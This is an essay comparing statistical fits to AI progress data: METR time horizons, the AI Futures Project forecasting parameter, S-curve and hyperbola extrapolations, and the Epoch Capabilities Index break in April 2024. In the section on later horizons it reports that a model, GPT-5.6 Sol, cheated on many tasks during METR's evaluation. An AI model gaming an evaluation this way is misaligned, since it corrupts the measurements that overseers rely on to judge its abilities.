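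If an AI model solved a task, that result adds −0.11 to the score if the predicted chance of success was 90%, and −2.30 if it was 10%. Higher scores are better, whereas lower is better for AIC. As in other forms of cross-validation, there is no explicit penalty for extra parameters. Refitting thousands of times would be slow, so software usually approximates the score by reweighting the results of a single fit.

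The four scores differ by at most about 6 points, which is not obviously small. A 6-point lead means that one version gave the left-out results a joint probability about 400 (e⁶) times as high as another version did. It corresponds to a gap of about 12 on the AIC scale, which would be nearly decisive under Burnham and Anderson's guidelines.

Whether 6 points matter depends on the standard error of the difference. The total gap is a sum of n small differences, one per result, so its standard error is roughly √n times their standard deviation. Suppose that 20 AI models each have a result on 228 tasks, which makes 4,560 results. A 6-point gap is then an average lead of 0.0013 per result. If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is 6.8 and the lead could easily be luck. If their standard deviation is 0.03, the standard error is 2.0 and the lead is three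 standard errors, which most analysts would take seriously. (Two is a common threshold.)

The standard errors of the two separate scores don't measure the uncertainty in their difference, because both versions do badly on the same surprising results and that shared part cancels when the scores are subtracted. The √n formula also assumes independent results, but results on similar tasks are correlated, so the real standard error is probably larger.

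The author treats the four curves as tied, and the curves' calibration supports this. All four have a Brier score (the average squared gap between predicted probability and outcome) of 0.067, while always guessing 50% would score 0.25. By contrast, Korenblit, a data science student, found a clear winner in a follow-up comment comparing three distributions for the scatter in human completion times. The best beat the other two by 67 and 122 points.

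However, a tie on ELPD-LOO may be only weak evidence that the four curves describe the trend equally well. In models of this kind, the left-out observation is usually one AI model's result on one task. If so, the AI model's other 200 or so results are still enough to estimate its ability closely, and the term vᵢ allows that ability to differ from the curve's value. All four curves then give nearly the same abilities and predictions, so a tie is almost guaranteed. A better test of the trends would leave out every result from the newest AI models and predict them from the older ones.

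Other parts of the analysis also require choosing which data to hold out. To compare formulas for the success curve, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) held out whole families of similar tasks, so that no formula was tested on near-duplicates of the tasks it was fitted to. Predictions were best when all AI models shared one steepness, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model adds more noise than information.

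### Where the forecasts separate

The post gives dates at which the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years. The saturating version almost never gets to either.

| Shape | One month: mean (95% interval) | 125 years: mean (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
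| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |

The mean dates from the linear and quadratic models are 10 months apart for a one-month time horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. Growing from one month to 125 years takes 10.6 doublings, at about 4.4 months per doubling in the linear model and an average of 2.4 months in the quadratic model.

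Each interval assumes that its curve has the right shape. The linear interval for the 125-year horizon is 28 months wide, which is less than the distance between the linear and quadratic means, so a forecaster who fitted only the line would leave out most of the dates that are likely under the quadratic. Giving the two shapes equal weight produces an interval from roughly late 2028 to mid-2033. Because both curves fit the data equally well, any reason to prefer the quadratic has to come from outside the fit.

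The dates in the table also look late compared with METR's working month of 167 hours, because the post seems to count hours around the clock. Thomas Kwa, the first author of METR's paper, read the post's 80% horizon for the newest AI model, from late 2025, as about 110 minutes. At 4.3 months per doubling, that horizon reaches 167 hours around March 2028 and a calendar month of 730 hours around the end of 2028. The post's date for a one-month horizon is February 2029, which is closer to the calendar-month date. If the thresholds are calendar time, the linear dates for a month or 125 years of working time would come about nine months earlier, but the curve shapes would still disagree about as much.

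### A singularity date that stayed where the prior put it

The author also tried a trend that goes to infinity at a finite date. The posterior for that date barely moved from the prior.

The posterior for the singularity date neither shifted nor narrowed from the prior, so all the dates that were plausible under the prior explain the task results about equally well. This is because the other constants can adjust to keep the curve close to the data. An analyst who reported the posterior median as the estimated singularity date would be repeating their own assumption. The unchanged posterior also isn't evidence against a singularity.

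Whether the data could shift the prior on the singularity date depends on which dates that prior allowed. A singularity a few weeks after the last data point would require horizons that were already rising steeply, so the data would probably have shifted a prior that favoured such dates. The AI coding assistants Codex and Claude Code chose the post's priors, and the author did no sensitivity analysis. This probably matters little for constants that thousands of results constrain tightly, but the estimated singularity date comes entirely from the prior. Plotting the prior and posterior together is an easy way to detect this problem for any parameter.

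### Earlier data, noisy clocks and 80% horizons

The main fit uses only AI models measured on METR's 1.1 suite, ending with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Kwa pointed out that METR has data back to 2019, and guessed that a line and a slightly upward-bending power law would fit the whole range best. Merging the two suites and refitting shrank the gap between the four versions to about 3 points, but the AI models from before Claude 3.5 Sonnet put a visible kink in the data that a single smooth curve fits poorly.

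A broken line is the obvious way to model a sudden change in slope. The author thought that one with a break around o1 fitted METR's original plots better by eye than a single line, but didn't run it because the fits take a long time. The comparison therefore covers only smooth curves.

Korenblit fitted a broken line, and the break landed in early 2024, with the slope rising from 0.41 to 3.14. Korenblit then used stacking, which weights the models so that their mixture best predicts left-out data. The broken line got 64% of the weight and the single line got 36%, but the two fitted almost equally well, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win". The slope ratio of 7.7 is far above the 1.4 that Epoch AI found. One possible cause is that METR's new suite gives GPT-4's March and November 2023 versions nearly the same horizon, about 3.5 minutes, which would make the early segment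 almost flat. The nearly eightfold change in slope barely improves the fit, as one would expect if the score mostly measures how well each line predicts individual task results.

All the credible intervals above are too narrow because the post treats the human times as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For experts' guesses, the error in the logarithm of the time has a standard deviation of about 1.05, compared with about 1.55 for the post's spread in difficulty in the same units. So when a task's time was guessed, error in that guess could account for nearly half of the variance that looks like unusual difficulty for AI.

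The link between time and difficulty is another assumption. *BRIDGE* (2026), which fits the same type of item response model across several benchmarks, found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and got a doubling time of about 6 months. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes suggests that the link isn't linear. If it is curved, the trends in ability and in the horizon can have different shapes. A 125-year horizon also relies on extending the link to tasks more than 8,000 times as long as METR's longest.

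METR's staff disputed the post's claims about 80% success more than they disputed its trends. The post distinguishes a "typical" horizon, the length at which an AI model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for its length, from a "marginal" horizon, which is shorter because it averages success over easy and hard tasks of the same length. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon is 21.1 minutes and the marginal horizon is 0.8 minutes. METR had reported 15 minutes, and the author argued that METR was overstating 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten because it measured something close to the typical horizon.

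Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to the marginal kind, because it fits one curve to results on all tasks, including the harder ones at each length. Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the marginal horizon is the right one to measure, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the post had mistaken errors in the estimated human times for real differences in difficulty. The post's author withdrew the claim that METR measures typical horizons, but wasn't convinced that METR's curve measures marginal ones.

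Changing the disputed definition of 80% success moves forecast dates less than a factor of 26 would suggest, and less than changing the shape of the curve does. A factor of 26 is 4.7 doublings, which take about 20 months at the linear rate, so the linear version's date for reaching a 125-year horizon moves from December 2032 to August 2034. In the quadratic version, doublings are faster by then, so the date moves by only 10 months.

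### One parameter, a decade of difference

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, has to choose the shape of the curve to make a forecast. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes a simulation that starts from METR's horizons and runs through the full automation of coding to superintelligence. One parameter, d, sets how hard each doubling of the horizon is relative to the one before. Doublings get easier if d is below 1 and harder if it is above 1. If d is exactly 1, they stay equally hard, which gives exponential growth.

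Suppose for simplicity that difficulty translates directly into time. If the next doubling takes D months, the ones after it take dD, d²D and so on, and n doublings take

D(1 + d + d² + … + dⁿ⁻¹) = D(1 − dⁿ)/(1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero, so even infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

T = D/(1 − d)

With D = 4 months and d = 0.92, T is 50 months. The horizon at time t is H(t) = H₀(1 − t/T)^(ln 2/ln d), where the exponent is −8.3. This curve has a finite-time singularity at t = T, and the Bayesian reanalysis couldn't narrow down the date of this kind of singularity.

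| d | Time to the limit | Doublings after 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 27 months | 3.7 | 14.2 | past the limit |
| 0.92 | 50 months | 3.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 |
| 1 | none | 3.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| 1.05 | none | 2.9 | 5.4 | 7.6 |

After a year, the d = 0.92 curve is ahead of the d = 1 curve by 0.3 doublings. METR's 95% intervals for recent AI models are much wider than that, at least 2 doublings. An exponential with a doubling time of 3.65 months instead of 4 would also give the same value at one year as the d = 0.92 curve. After two years the lead is 1.8 doublings, which might be detectable across several AI models, but by then the d = 0.92 curve is only 26 months from its limit.

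Dividing D by 1 − d also magnifies any error in D. At d = 0.92, each extra month in the present doubling time delays the limit by 12.5 months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lowered its estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5, which in this simple version brings the limit forward from 69 months to between 50 and 56.

The full simulation measures the difficulty of a doubling by the effective compute it requires, meaning training compute adjusted for better software. Its dates therefore also depend on how fast companies add chips and how much AI speeds up research. With the default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moves the simulation's date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With faster assumptions, raising d from 0.85 to 1 moves it from December 2027 to November 2034.

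Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, reported a similar sensitivity in his forecast for Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. With his other settings fixed, switching to a pure exponential moved the date from 2029 to 2034. Using the recent doubling time of about 4 months moved the exponential date back to 2030. A forecaster who treats a recent break in the trend as permanent can therefore get nearly the same date as one who assumes superexponential growth.

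The modellers set d below 1 for a theoretical reason. They expect AI to eventually outperform people at tasks of every length, which would make the horizon infinite, and an exponential never becomes infinite. It seems odd that an AI could reliably do any ten-year project but need four more doublings before it could do a 160-year one.

A reasonable objection is that long tasks have more steps as well as harder ones. If an AI has a fixed chance ε per hour of making an error it can't recover from, its 50% horizon is about (ln 2)/ε hours, which is finite unless ε is zero. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so an error rate that falls by a constant percentage each year gives exponential growth. Even if the modellers are right about where the curve ends up, their argument doesn't show when it starts to bend away from an exponential, or that one value of d should apply from now until it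 gets there.

In a comment, a main author of METR's paper accepts that there is a good argument for eventual superexponential growth but says there is little data on how superexponential it will be. The author also notes that changing d alone can move the predicted date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

Kokotajlo didn't count the 2024 speed-up as strong evidence for d below 1 either, because other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones with no theoretical reason to go to infinity, and companies had begun scaling up reinforcement learning that year. He expected that they wouldn't be able to keep scaling it as fast, and that growth would return towards its long-run average from about the end of 2025. Faisal reports a 3.6-month doubling time for November 2026, which shows no sign of this slowdown so far. That doesn't establish that doublings are getting steadily easier,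 because a lasting break in the trend in 2024 would look much the same.

### The model in 2026

By August 2026 the forecasters were relying less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when Automated Coder arrives. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight, partly because disagreement about superexponential growth leads to vastly different forecasts from time horizons, while the forecasters think it matters much less for uplift.

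The uplift method, in its simplest form, is another exponential extrapolation. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x, the level needed for Automated Coder at 20x, and the doubling time of uplift minus one at 5 months. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the inputs to all three methods and acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their overall medians still ranged from November 2027 (Kokotajlo) to January 2030 (Lifland).

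Three months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, which the forecasters converted to a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. In August, the simulation had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three.

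They responded by keeping only the simulated histories that match METR's estimate. In those histories, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the work of a company's entire research staff, is February 2027. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Simpler extrapolations in the same update mostly give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

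Filtering is a legitimate way to update a forecast, but here it relies on the extreme tail of a distribution that the new evidence had just cast doubt on. The dates in that tail depend heavily on assumptions that had little effect on the August medians. Requiring the runs to also match a second estimate, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, moved the forecast later again, because the runs that reach 1.7 by November typically have faster growth than those two figures imply.

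## Fits that predict a plateau or a singularity

Two analyses of METR's time horizons reached opposite long-run conclusions from nearly the same data. In August 2025, a LessWrong post fitted a hyperbola in which the horizon becomes infinite by November 2026. Six months later, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve in which the horizon levels off at a few hours. METR has since published enough new horizons to check both forecasts.

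### An S-curve with its midpoint in June 2025

Ge and colleagues used the 15 AI models that METR counted as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their simpler fit is a single S-curve defined by its ceiling L, early growth rate r and midpoint, or inflection, m. The best fit puts m at 6 June 2025. METR had tried an S-curve in its own paper, found an inflection far in the future, and dismissed a plateau for that reason.

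An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so doubling the value there gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's horizons at the time as 92 minutes for o3, 110 for Grok 4 and 137 for GPT-5. Interpolating between o3 (April 2025) and Grok 4 (July) gives 103 minutes at the 6 June midpoint, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

One AI model's estimated horizon was already above that. METR published a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, but the paper's data don't include it. METR (2026) gives the estimate as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The interval includes 3.4 hours, so this estimate alone couldn't refute the S-curve.

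The second fit builds the horizon h(t) from two components:

h(t) = γ₁ · B(t) · (1 + γ₂ · R(t))

B(t) is the base model's ability, which comes mostly from larger models and more data. R(t) is the ability added by reasoning training, and is zero for models without that training. Each component is an S-curve with its own slope and midpoint, and the trend has six constants in total. The fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for the base and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026, then levels off.

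A series of technologies, each of which eventually levels off, can look like one exponential. Ge and colleagues prove a simplified version of this for a product of k S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints. Before the first midpoint, every factor grows like e^t, so the product grows like e^(kt). The growth rate then falls as each factor levels off, and growth stops after the last midpoint. On this view, exponential progress continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive, so forecasters have to judge whether to expect another one as large as reasoning.

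That seems a sensible way to think about AI progress, but the theorem's curve bends the wrong way for METR's data. On a logarithmic scale, S-curves and their products can only bend downward. METR's data bend upward because doubling times have been shorter since 2024. Unlike the single S-curve, the six-constant fit can match this, because 1 + γ₂R(t) bends upward when reasoning first arrives.

### How the S-curve got the lowest error

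Ge and colleagues compare five curves by mean squared error (MSE), the average squared gap between the curve and METR's estimate of each horizon. The last column below gives the square root of the MSE, a typical miss in minutes. A spline is a flexible curve made of polynomial pieces.

| Curve | Constants in the trend | Fitted to | MSE | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 3 | Horizons | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
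| Combined, with S-curves | 6 | Task results | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 2 | Logarithms of horizons | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Combined, with splines | 14 | Task results | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Combined, with exponentials | 6 | Task results | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The bottom row shows that something is wrong with the comparison. The combined model with exponentials becomes METR's exponential when γ₂ shrinks to zero, so if both fits had minimised the same error, the combined one could not have done worse, yet its MSE is more than eight times as high. The 14-constant spline also fits worse than a curve with two constants. These rankings depend heavily on what each fit minimised.

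Only the single S-curve was fitted by minimising the error in the table. METR's exponential was fitted by minimising errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for GPT-2 and GPT-5. When errors are measured in squared minutes, the early AI models hardly count. Predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 would add 16 to the sum of squared errors, while a prediction 10% too low for GPT-5 would add 188. A curve can therefore have a much lower error in the table than its rivals even if it bends the wrong way on a logarithmic scale.

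The AIC lead of 36 that the two errors would give the single S-curve over METR's exponential is meaningless because the two models were fitted on different scales.

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with METR's curve isn't fair and that all five errors are in-sample, meaning that they score each curve on the points used to fit it. They put more weight on the comparison among the three combined versions, where S-curves beat exponentials by a factor of 14. Those three were at least fitted to the same task results, but the table scores them on a different measure, squared error in minutes, and a few recent AI models dominate that score.

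### A hyperbola with a limit in November 2026

The LessWrong post appeared shortly after METR measured GPT-5. Its curve is

H(t) = C/(t_S − t)^q

where t_S is the date on which the horizon becomes infinite and q is a positive constant that controls how abruptly this happens. The author borrowed the form from condensed-matter physics, in which some quantities diverge this way near a critical point. It can also come from feedback. If progress is proportional to the current horizon, dH/dt = kH and growth is exponential. If progress speeds up more than proportionally, so that dH/dt = kH^(1 + 1/q), the solution is this hyperbola.

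The author fitted the curve separately for several values of q:

| q | Fitted limit date | Time from a one-month horizon to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 1 month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 3.6 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 7.4 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 12 months |

The error kept falling until q reached 40, but the author ruled out values above 3. One reason was that such exponents are usually close to 1 in physical systems. The other was that an AI that can do month-long tasks should be nearly able to do tasks of any length. The author attributed this view to a METR researcher, who replied that he hadn't meant this.

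Without the cap on q, the data don't determine a limit date. Each increase of 1 in q moves the limit about 6.4 months later, and at that spacing q = 40 would put it around 2046. The spacing is regular because the hyperbola's growth rate is q/(t_S − t), so if the data show a growth rate g at some date, the limit must fall about q/g after that date. A spacing of 6.4 months corresponds to a doubling time of 4.5 months. The limit date therefore depends on the author's choice of q as well as on the growth rate in the data. A hyperbola with a large q and a distant limit is almost an exponential, so the falling error was evidence against a nearby singularity.

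The date is also sensitive to individual AI models. With q = 3, a hyperbola through just o3 and GPT-5 reaches infinity in October 2027. Replacing o3 with Grok 4, which was released twelve weeks later, moves the date fourteen months earlier, to August 2026. A fit to the whole series would move less when one point changes.

A commenter then found a mistake in the code. It fitted the hyperbola to the horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared both on the horizons, much like the comparison with METR's curve in Ge and colleagues' table. In that comparison, the q = 2 hyperbola had a total squared error of 0.21 and the exponential had 1.29. When the commenter fitted both to the horizons, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also fitted much better when both were fitted to the logarithms. The author agreed and added a correction to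 the post.

The same commenter tried two more curves. A double exponential, which grows much faster later on, looked almost identical to the exponential over the existing data and had a similar error. An S-curve had a lower error and predicted much slower growth. So in August 2025, choosing the curve with the lowest in-sample error already produced a forecast of a plateau. The commenter advised "extreme caution" about extrapolating beyond the short term.

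### Checking the forecasts against later horizons

The table compares the curves' predictions with METR's later measurements, in hours. The seven-month exponential starts from GPT-5's 137 minutes, and the 4.5-month one is the commenter's corrected fit.

| | Early February 2026 | 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | under 3.4 | under 3.4 |
| Combined S-curves | about 4 | at most about 12 |
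| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 4.1 | 10.5 |
| Exponential, doubling every 4.5 months | 5.6 | 24 |
| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 10 | infinite |
| Measured | 12 (Claude Opus 4.6) | about 40 (GPT-6 Astra) |

The 12-hour figure for the combined S-curves is a rough upper limit. The forecast follows METR's exponential until July 2026, and the line with a seven-month doubling time reaches about 6 hours on 6 June, the midpoint of the reasoning curve. If base ability has nearly levelled off by then, the remaining half of the reasoning curve can at most double the total.

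The measured values come from newer task suites, so the comparison is less direct. METR's January 2026 revision raised GPT-5's horizon by a factor of 1.55. Scaling the forecasts by the same factor raises the two ceilings to 5.3 and 19 hours.

The single S-curve failed within months. Opus 4.6's interval starts at 5 hours, just below the scaled ceiling of 5.3 hours, but the interval for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added on 8 May 2026, starts at 8.5 hours. This is very hard to reconcile with the ceiling, even allowing for the change of suite.

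The combined forecast takes longer to test because it put the plateau after July 2026. Mythos Preview's result is inconclusive, with an interval that extends to 55 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol's result, from METR's June evaluation, is even less conclusive because the model cheated on many tasks. METR (2026) puts its horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if those attempts are discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success, and doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The evidence from November is better: GPT-6 Astra's work-week horizon is twice the scaled ceiling, and Faisal reports no break in the exponential trend. A plateau beginning in mid-2026 now looks unlikely, at least on METR's tasks.

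Progress may differ on work that a program can't score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI models to design new evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the results useful. The time-horizon trend can't show whether ability at such work is levelling off or hasn't yet started to rise quickly.

The hyperbola is easier to test because it predicts an infinite horizon at a specific date. All three limit dates that the author considered plausible have passed, and horizons are still finite. But the q = 3 curve did predict well for a while. It gave about 10 hours for early February 2026, which was closer to Opus 4.6's 12 hours than either exponential's prediction. Someone choosing a curve that month by its latest prediction could easily have chosen this one, even though it predicted an infinite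 horizon nine months later.

The seven-month exponential was also wrong. In November it was too low by a factor of nearly four, or 2.4 after scaling for the new suite. The 4.5-month exponential gives 37 hours after scaling, which is very close, but nobody had much reason in August 2025 to prefer it to METR's long-run line.

### Why ceilings and limit dates can't be estimated early

Well before the midpoint of an S-curve, e^(−r(t − m)) is much larger than 1, so the 1 in the denominator hardly matters:

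L/(1 + e^(−r(t − m))) ≈ L · e^(−rm) · e^(rt)

This is an exponential with growth rate r. Early data can determine r and the product L · e^(−rm), but they can't separate the ceiling L from the midpoint m. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint later by one doubling time, (ln 2)/r, leaves the product unchanged. A ceiling a thousand times higher fits the early data equally well if the midpoint is about ten doubling times later.

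An S-curve diverges slowly from the exponential it started on. Three doubling times before the midpoint, it is 11% below the exponential. One doubling time before, it is 33% below, and at the midpoint it is 50% below. METR's intervals for recent AI models are too wide to detect the slowdown reliably from a single horizon, even at the midpoint.

The hyperbola has the same problem. Measure t from today, and let T be the time left until the limit and H₀ the current horizon. Then

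ln(H/H₀) = −q ln(1 − t/T) = q(t/T + t²/(2T²) + …)

While t is small compared with T, the first term dominates and growth is exponential at rate q/T. The data determine that ratio, but many pairs of q and T produce it. The q = 3 hyperbola and its matching exponential both start from GPT-5 in August 2025, and six months later the hyperbola is less than half a doubling higher. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* had the same difficulty estimating a singularity date with Bayesian fits.

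The inflection fitted by Ge and colleagues depends on differences much smaller than the measurement errors. They see the horizons since o1-preview as the straight middle section of an S-curve, and could argue that the approximation doesn't apply because the curve had already passed its midpoint. But over a short enough period, a straight line and an exponential are nearly the same. Between o3 and GPT-5, which came out on either side of the supposed inflection, the horizon grew at a rate of one doubling every six and a half months, close to METR's long-run trend. For Grok 4's release date in between, a straight line through those two points gives 125 minutes and an exponential gives 124. METR measured 110 minutes.

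Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they leave open whether growth will continue. That more modest claim holds up even though their curves did badly. METR's data don't guarantee that growth will stay exponential, and the argument about breakthroughs gives a plausible way for it to end. The version for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, *Position*, makes a much stronger claim in its subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, which the fits don't support.

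The LessWrong author can fairly claim that a constant growth rate isn't guaranteed either, and the shorter doubling times since 2024 are some evidence against one. But a faster rate doesn't imply a finite limit date.

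## The April 2024 break in the Epoch Capabilities Index

The trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) changes slope in April 2024. This is useful evidence that the rate of AI progress changed, because METR's time horizons all come from one task suite, while the ECI uses scores from dozens of other published benchmarks. But Epoch AI has to combine those benchmarks into one scale, and an error in that step could change the slope even if the rate of progress stayed the same.

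### Joining benchmarks into one scale

No single benchmark lasts long enough to show a long trend. Weak AI models all score near zero on it, strong ones all score near 100%, and it separates only those in between. The ECI gets round this by estimating a capability C for each AI model, together with a difficulty D and a slope α for each benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the item response formula from the Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks, with the slope in the role of discrimination. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes:

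| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The benchmarks can share a scale because many AI models have taken more than one of them. Suppose an AI model scores 90% on an old benchmark and 20% on a new one, and a later model scores 98% and 60%. The first model's results show how much harder the new benchmark is. The later model is close to the old benchmark's ceiling, so its lead shows mainly on the new one. The software adjusts every capability, difficulty and slope at once, without using release dates, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

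*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, applied the method to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. About four in five of the possible pairs of model and benchmark had no score.

Benchmark scores don't determine the scale's zero point or unit size. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves C − D unchanged, and doubling them all while halving the slopes leaves α(C − D) unchanged. The paper therefore fixes the difficulty and slope of one benchmark, while the public index fixes the index values of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Those two models are 0.84 apart in the paper's units, so one unit equals about 24 index points.

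Until November 2026, Epoch AI fitted the index by least squares, with a small penalty that pulled capabilities, difficulties and slopes towards zero. Barry and Emilia Álvarez then replaced this method with a Bayesian fit. All estimates of the April 2024 break predate the change.

### A detector with many false alarms

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* proposes using the scale to detect a sudden speed-up, such as might follow if AI took over AI research. The method fits a broken line to the frontier series, using the breakpoint that gives the best fit. It detects an acceleration if the ratio of the slope after the breakpoint to the slope before it exceeds a threshold, which the paper sets at 2 for the historical record.

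The researchers tested the detector on synthetic data, for which they knew the true capabilities. In their example settings, 600 AI models appear over ten years. Capability rises steadily until the start of 2027 and twice as fast after that, with random noise of 0.05 units around the line. Thirty benchmarks get harder at a constant rate. Each AI model is tested on a random quarter of them, and only scores between 5% and 95% count.

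When noise was moderate and every AI model sped up, the detector found a doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half to four times the baseline made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all AI models accelerated than when only a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made surprisingly little difference.

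The detector also raised false alarms in an average of 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the observation window. Even if the detector caught every real acceleration, with the average false-alarm rate an alarm would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who gave a doubling a 10% chance beforehand would then raise that to 23%.

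At the paper's average rate of 0.55 units a year, three months of doubled progress puts the frontier only 0.14 units above the old line, which is less than three times the noise in one AI model's capability. A rule that uses the slope ratio and ignores its uncertainty will therefore often mistake chance variation in a few AI models for a change in the rate of progress. The paper calls the method ad hoc and recommends treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

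Even these tests were easier than reality in two ways. The simulated acceleration was a sharp break, exactly the shape the detector fits, whereas Epoch AI cautions in its summary of the paper that real accelerations "might be more continuous". The simulated benchmarks also got harder without changing in kind, so the tests can't show what happens when new benchmarks measure different skills.

On real scores from 2023 onwards, the detector put a break in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year (about 8 index points) before the break and 0.689 (about 16 points) after it. The ratio of the two slopes, 1.95, is just below the detector's threshold of 2, so the change did not count as an acceleration. Adding the sparse scores from before 2023 lowered the ratio to 1.7 and moved the break to mid-2024.

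### Seventeen records

In December 2025, Epoch AI did a similar analysis on the index itself, using 149 AI models released since December 2021. The index normally excludes AI models from before 2023, but Epoch AI included them here to cover a longer period. The frontier series consists of the 17 AI models that set a record. Epoch AI fitted a broken line to this series, trying 5,000 possible break dates.

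The best-fitting break date was 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, a slope ratio of 1.85. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that conversion, the time horizon doubled every 7.2 months before the break and every 3.9 months after it, very close to METR's slow and fast rates.

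The broken line beat the single line by 5.2 on AIC and 3.4 on BIC. Epoch AI converted these gaps into odds of 13.5 to 1 and 5.7 to 1. With only 17 points, though, the AICc gap is 1.6 (counting the error variance as a parameter), or odds of about 2 to 1.

Epoch AI also resampled the 17 points with replacement 2,000 times, and the broken line had the lower AIC in 90% of the resamples. That figure overstates the support for a break, because a typical resample contains only about 11 different AI models, but the AIC formula still uses a sample size of 17.

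The bootstrap intervals show how loosely the data pin down the break:

| | Best fit | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break (points a year) | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break (points a year) | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| Slope ratio | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Breakpoint | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

Epoch AI advises caution with scores from before 2023, and these have a large effect on the slope ratio. Gopher, a DeepMind model from December 2021, has a score of 104 with an interval from 82 to 110. Four of the six records before the break come from December 2021 to March 2022, and they rise 14.6 points in 97 days. No later stretch of that length is nearly as steep. The likely reason is that the first model in any series automatically counts as a record, and the earliest AI models in this one were easy to beat.

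Without the early scores, the acceleration remains but is larger, although Epoch AI reports that its conclusions don't change substantially. A fit to only the 13 records from GPT-4 onwards, with the break still on 8 April, gives slopes of 2.7 and 16.2 points a year. The slope ratio rises to 6, and the AICc gap grows from 1.6 to 9.8.

GPT-4 causes most of this. It was a large advance, and no AI model on the index beat it for almost a year. A pre-break line that starts with GPT-4 is therefore nearly flat, while one that starts with Gopher includes the climb to GPT-4. The slope after the break is almost the same either way, so it is a much better basis for a forecast than the ratio.

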